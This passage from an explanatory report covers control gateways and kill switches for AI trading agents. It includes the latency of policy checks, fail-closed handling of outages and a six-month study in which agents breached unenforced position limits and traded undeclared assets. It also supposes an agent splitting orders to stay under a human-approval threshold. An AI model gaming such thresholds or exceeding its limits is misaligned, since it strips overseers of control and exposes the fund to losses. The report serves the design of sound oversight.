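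Suppliers claim similar speeds for hardware that does the checking. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* reports that NanoSpeed advertised checks on quantity, value and price in under half a microsecond for the London Stock Exchange. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* reports that the company claimed under 60 nanoseconds for the American exchange group CME. A-Team Insight reports an older claim by Fixnetix of more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds, although an order took at least 740 nanoseconds to pass through the whole gateway.

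| What does the work | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in hardware | Under 60 to under 500 nanoseconds | Suppliers' own claims |
| A model of Cedar written in Lean | About 5 microseconds | AWS's own tests |
| Open Policy Agent in Omega | 39.8 milliseconds | Research prototype |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters | 0.71 to 1.30 seconds | One decision on a GPU, in simulated trading |
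| TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds | Median of five runs in its fastest configuration |

The table can't be used to rank the two policy engines because they ran different policies in different set-ups. *Cedar* (2024), a paper by the language's developers, reports that Cedar performs far better than Rego in their own comparison.

The times that *Exstill* reports for the 14-billion-parameter model come from a benchmark in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark replays historical prices second by second, and its simulated exchange gives faster agents better prices. Speeding up the models raised daily returns until the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from speed.

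If a model takes one second to choose an order, a 40-millisecond check adds 4% to the delay. Running the check in hardware would save the fund almost no time, though its broker may need hardware checks for customers whose programs trade in microseconds.

A slow check can still cause long delays when many orders arrive at once, because the fund's ledger approves only one at a time. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, the gateway handles 25 orders a second. If a faulty agent sends 1,000 a second for ten seconds, 9,750 orders are left waiting, and a sale that arrives next waits six and a half minutes. The gateway can prevent this by limiting each agent's order rate before orders reach the ledger, and cancellations should skip the queue.

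### What the gateway can do in advance

Much of the work doesn't have to happen while an order waits.

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| For each new policy | Tests, automated analysis and signatures |
| At the start of a session | Attesting the machine and the build, releasing the broker key, opening the encrypted connection |
| At intervals during the session | Renewing the attestation evidence, looking for withdrawn approvals, comparing the ledger with the broker's records |
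| For every order | Fetching the current price, checking the limits, reserving exposure, assigning an identifier, signing the decision record |

Omega's attestation took about 26 seconds for the first request, which is too long to repeat for every order. But the gateway must not save time by reusing an earlier decision, because every approved purchase changes the exposure.

### When the policy engine stops answering

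Suppose that at 11:00 the fund holds $3.9 million of shares and has an open order to buy $300,000 more, so its exposure is $4.2 million. The policy engine crashes and stays down for an hour, during which the shares fall by 10%. The gateway is fail-closed, so it refuses any request that gets no decision within half a second. It also has to ignore any "allow" that arrives late, because the ledger may have changed by then.

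What the outage costs depends on what the gateway still lets through.

| Rule during the outage | Open purchase | Shares already held | Loss from the 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | May still trade | The agent can't sell | Up to $420,000 |
| Allow only cancellations | The agent can cancel it | The agent can't sell | $390,000 if it cancels in time |
| Also allow orders that reduce exposure | The agent can cancel it | The agent can sell | About $195,000 if it also sells half at once |

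Refusing everything is the worst of these options and the easiest to build by accident, if the gateway treats a cancellation like any other tool call. Allowing only cancellations is a sensible default for an outage of a few minutes. Nandi and colleagues apply the same rule to accounts that cancel too often, so their throttle would also block a sale.

Partial failures are easier to miss than a crash. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's validator rules out type errors only for requests that match the schema, so the gateway has to reject all other requests before Cedar evaluates them. An old exposure figure is worse than a missing one because it looks valid. If the position database freezes at 10:40 and keeps returning $4.2 million, neither the schema nor the policy will reveal the problem. The fund can timestamp the figure and refuse purchases once it is more than a few seconds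 old.

### Deciding whether an order reduces exposure

An exception for orders that reduce exposure is difficult to apply because the gateway has to use it when its data is least reliable. Suppose the ledger shows 10,000 shares of one company at $50, but the fund's manager has just sold 6,000 of them by telephone. The agent now asks to sell 10,000. According to the ledger, this would bring the holding to zero. The fund would actually go from owning $200,000 of the shares to being $300,000 short, and it would have to buy 6,000 shares back at whatever price it could get.

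When an agent exchanges one holding for another, the effect on its exposure depends on current prices. Selling 5,000 shares at $50 and buying 2,400 shares of another company at $100 reduces exposure by $10,000. If the $50 price is out of date and those shares now trade at $45, the same exchange increases exposure by $15,000.

A gateway that simply adds up positions will count a hedge as more exposure. An agreement to sell euros later, for example, is a new position, even if it protects the fund's European shares. To let hedges through, the fund needs a separate rule that compares them with the shares they protect, and that rule also needs correct position data.

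A narrower exception is safer. The gateway could allow only sales of a single stock with a minimum price, capped at the recorded holding minus any shares it has already reserved for other sales. It should first confirm the holding with the broker. If the broker can't confirm it, a person should decide.

### A six-month trading record

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage and a breached limit in a real system. The study followed four AI agents from 12 February to 27 August 2026. Each had its own strategy, such as trend following, and traded mostly cryptocurrency contracts. A language model chose the asset, direction, profit target and stop (the price at which to cut a loss), and ordinary software carried out the trades.

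The agents closed 2,627 positions, of which 2,144 were simulated at live market prices. The other 483, all from 21 July onwards, used real orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The researchers work for Hygentra, which sells trading agents and paid for the study. They say they have published the trade records and analysis code, so outsiders can repeat most of the tests.

The agents kept 97.5% of their gross losses within the stops they had declared, and none set wider stops after a loss. The agent that lost money on average passed these tests too. But the results reflect the software more than the models, because the software executed the stops. Simulated trades also don't have the price gaps and delays that can cause a real stop order to fill at a worse price.

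The agents were worse at keeping to limits that nothing seems to have enforced. Each run of an agent had a maximum of five open positions, but one run stayed above five for 28 days and reached seven. From May, each agent had two runs at once, and the researchers tested them separately, so an agent could have held ten positions and still passed. The log also contains 165 positions in two cryptocurrencies that weren't on the declared list, which none of the five tests of rule-following covered. A gateway like the fund's could have refused all of these trades.

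A configuration change disabled the stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August, when the agents were already placing real orders. Prices rose sharply in that period, and clean-up programs eventually closed 30 positions that the agents' own exit rules should have closed. The outage happened to make the results look better. Without those 30 trades, one agent's summed returns fall from +9.9 to −4.7 percentage points. The study can't show how much money was at risk, because about 89% of the records lack a position size.

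### What a kill switch has to do

European rules require trading firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately, but cancelling orders is only part of stopping an agent. The sequence of steps also matters, because if the fund first revokes its only broker key, it can't use that key to cancel orders.

1. **Block new orders.** The gateway refuses everything from the agent except cancellations. This takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the broker or the model.
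2. **Cancel open orders.** The gateway sends the cancellations itself, preferably with a second key that can only cancel.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The fund revokes the order key and any other login or key the agent could use, including those for other brokers.
4. **Find orders in transit.** An order that left the gateway just before the block may reach the broker just after the cancellations. The gateway keeps asking the broker about every order it has sent, and cancels again if necessary, until each one has traded, expired or been cancelled.
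5. **Stop the agent's other work.** Scheduled tasks and helper agents can carry on after the main program has stopped.

One person, or an automatic rule, should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should be harder. The fund could require a risk officer and a second person to agree that they know what caused the stop, that the ledger matches the broker's records and that the approved build is running. The agent must not have access to the restart function. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

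A kill switch can't reverse a completed trade. If the agent has bought 12,000 shares at $50 and the price is now $48, selling them loses $24,000. An exchange may cancel a trade at an obviously wrong price, but the fund can't count on that.

Blockchain transfers are usually final once the network has settled them, unless the recipient returns the assets or the issuer has kept the power to reverse the transfer. Revoking access is also harder than with a broker, which can cancel an API key. A blockchain generally keeps accepting signatures from a stolen private key, so the fund has to move its remaining assets to a new key before the thief moves them. It also has to withdraw any standing permissions the agent has granted, because those keep working after the agent stops.

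### Stopping many agents at once

A kill switch could also sell the agent's holdings automatically, but a simulation by Wang and Saxena suggests this is dangerous if many agents do it. They first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in various market conditions. After a fake headline about an SEC investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that made these decisions at the same rates.

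With 400 agents, the headline pushed the price down by about 9.6%. Freezing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without using a model, reduced the drop to 1.1%. Stopping an agent from trading once it had lost 3% also reduced the damage. Selling its shares instead made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next.

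In the simulation, when agents that sell on falling prices made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, they deepened a crash from 17.3% to 35.9%. The simulation has one stock, very simple agents and an assumed number of other buyers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They do suggest that although a single fund is safer if it can sell during an outage, a market in which every fund sells automatically may be much less safe. Letting a person sell after a halt seems a better compromise than having the switch sell automatically.

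The pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of 300 simulated headline runs, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which fell too. In *Agents of change*, a speech published on 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the Bank's experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find which features of agents cause herding. Breeden said this work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

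The speech announced no such mechanism. It also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. In April the Bank had told a parliamentary committee that it was already running simulations of AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

### What agents do after a refusal

When the engine refuses a $900,000 purchase because only $800,000 of room is left under the limit, the agent may send the same order again, which will be refused again unless exposure has fallen. It may instead cut the order to $800,000, or sell another holding to make room, which the limits allow but the fund's manager may not want. It may also give up, which is harmless for a single purchase but not if the refused order was meant to hedge shares the agent has already bought.

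FORGE's higher scores on customer-service tasks suggest that clear reasons for a refusal help the agent. Each refusal should also indicate whether a retry could succeed. An agent that can't distinguish "this share is not on the list" from "the position database is down" may keep retrying an order that can't succeed. The gateway could pause the agent and alert someone after, say, five refusals in ten minutes. It should discard orders refused during an outage rather than save them for later, because the agent chose them based on old prices.

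Some controls make retrying useless. Nandi and colleagues' throttle doesn't count rejected orders, so an agent can't lower its share of cancellations by sending more orders and has to wait.

### Human approval and wrong refusals

Asking a person to approve every order works only at low volume. If the agent proposes 200 orders a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer needs 400 minutes, slightly longer than the American stock market is open. The reviewer would probably start approving orders without reading them. Breeden called having a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

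The fund could require a person to approve only orders above $500,000, but an agent that learns the threshold may start placing orders for $499,000. The rule should therefore apply to the total of related orders over a period such as an hour. While an order waits for approval, the gateway must either reserve exposure for it, which may lead it to refuse other good orders, or check the limits again after the approval. Either way, the approval should expire after a few minutes, since the price will have moved.

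Automatic controls also stop good orders. In calm hours, when there was nothing to protect against, the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the loss limit, it still kept each crash within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

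The fund can estimate what its rules cost. If a rule wrongly refuses two purchases a day that would each have earned $50 on average, it costs about $25,000 over 250 trading days, so it breaks even if it prevents one loss of that size a year. Wrongly refused sales need to be counted separately because they can cost much more. Being unable to sell during the one-hour outage cost the fund up to $390,000, more than 15 times the yearly cost of the refused purchases.
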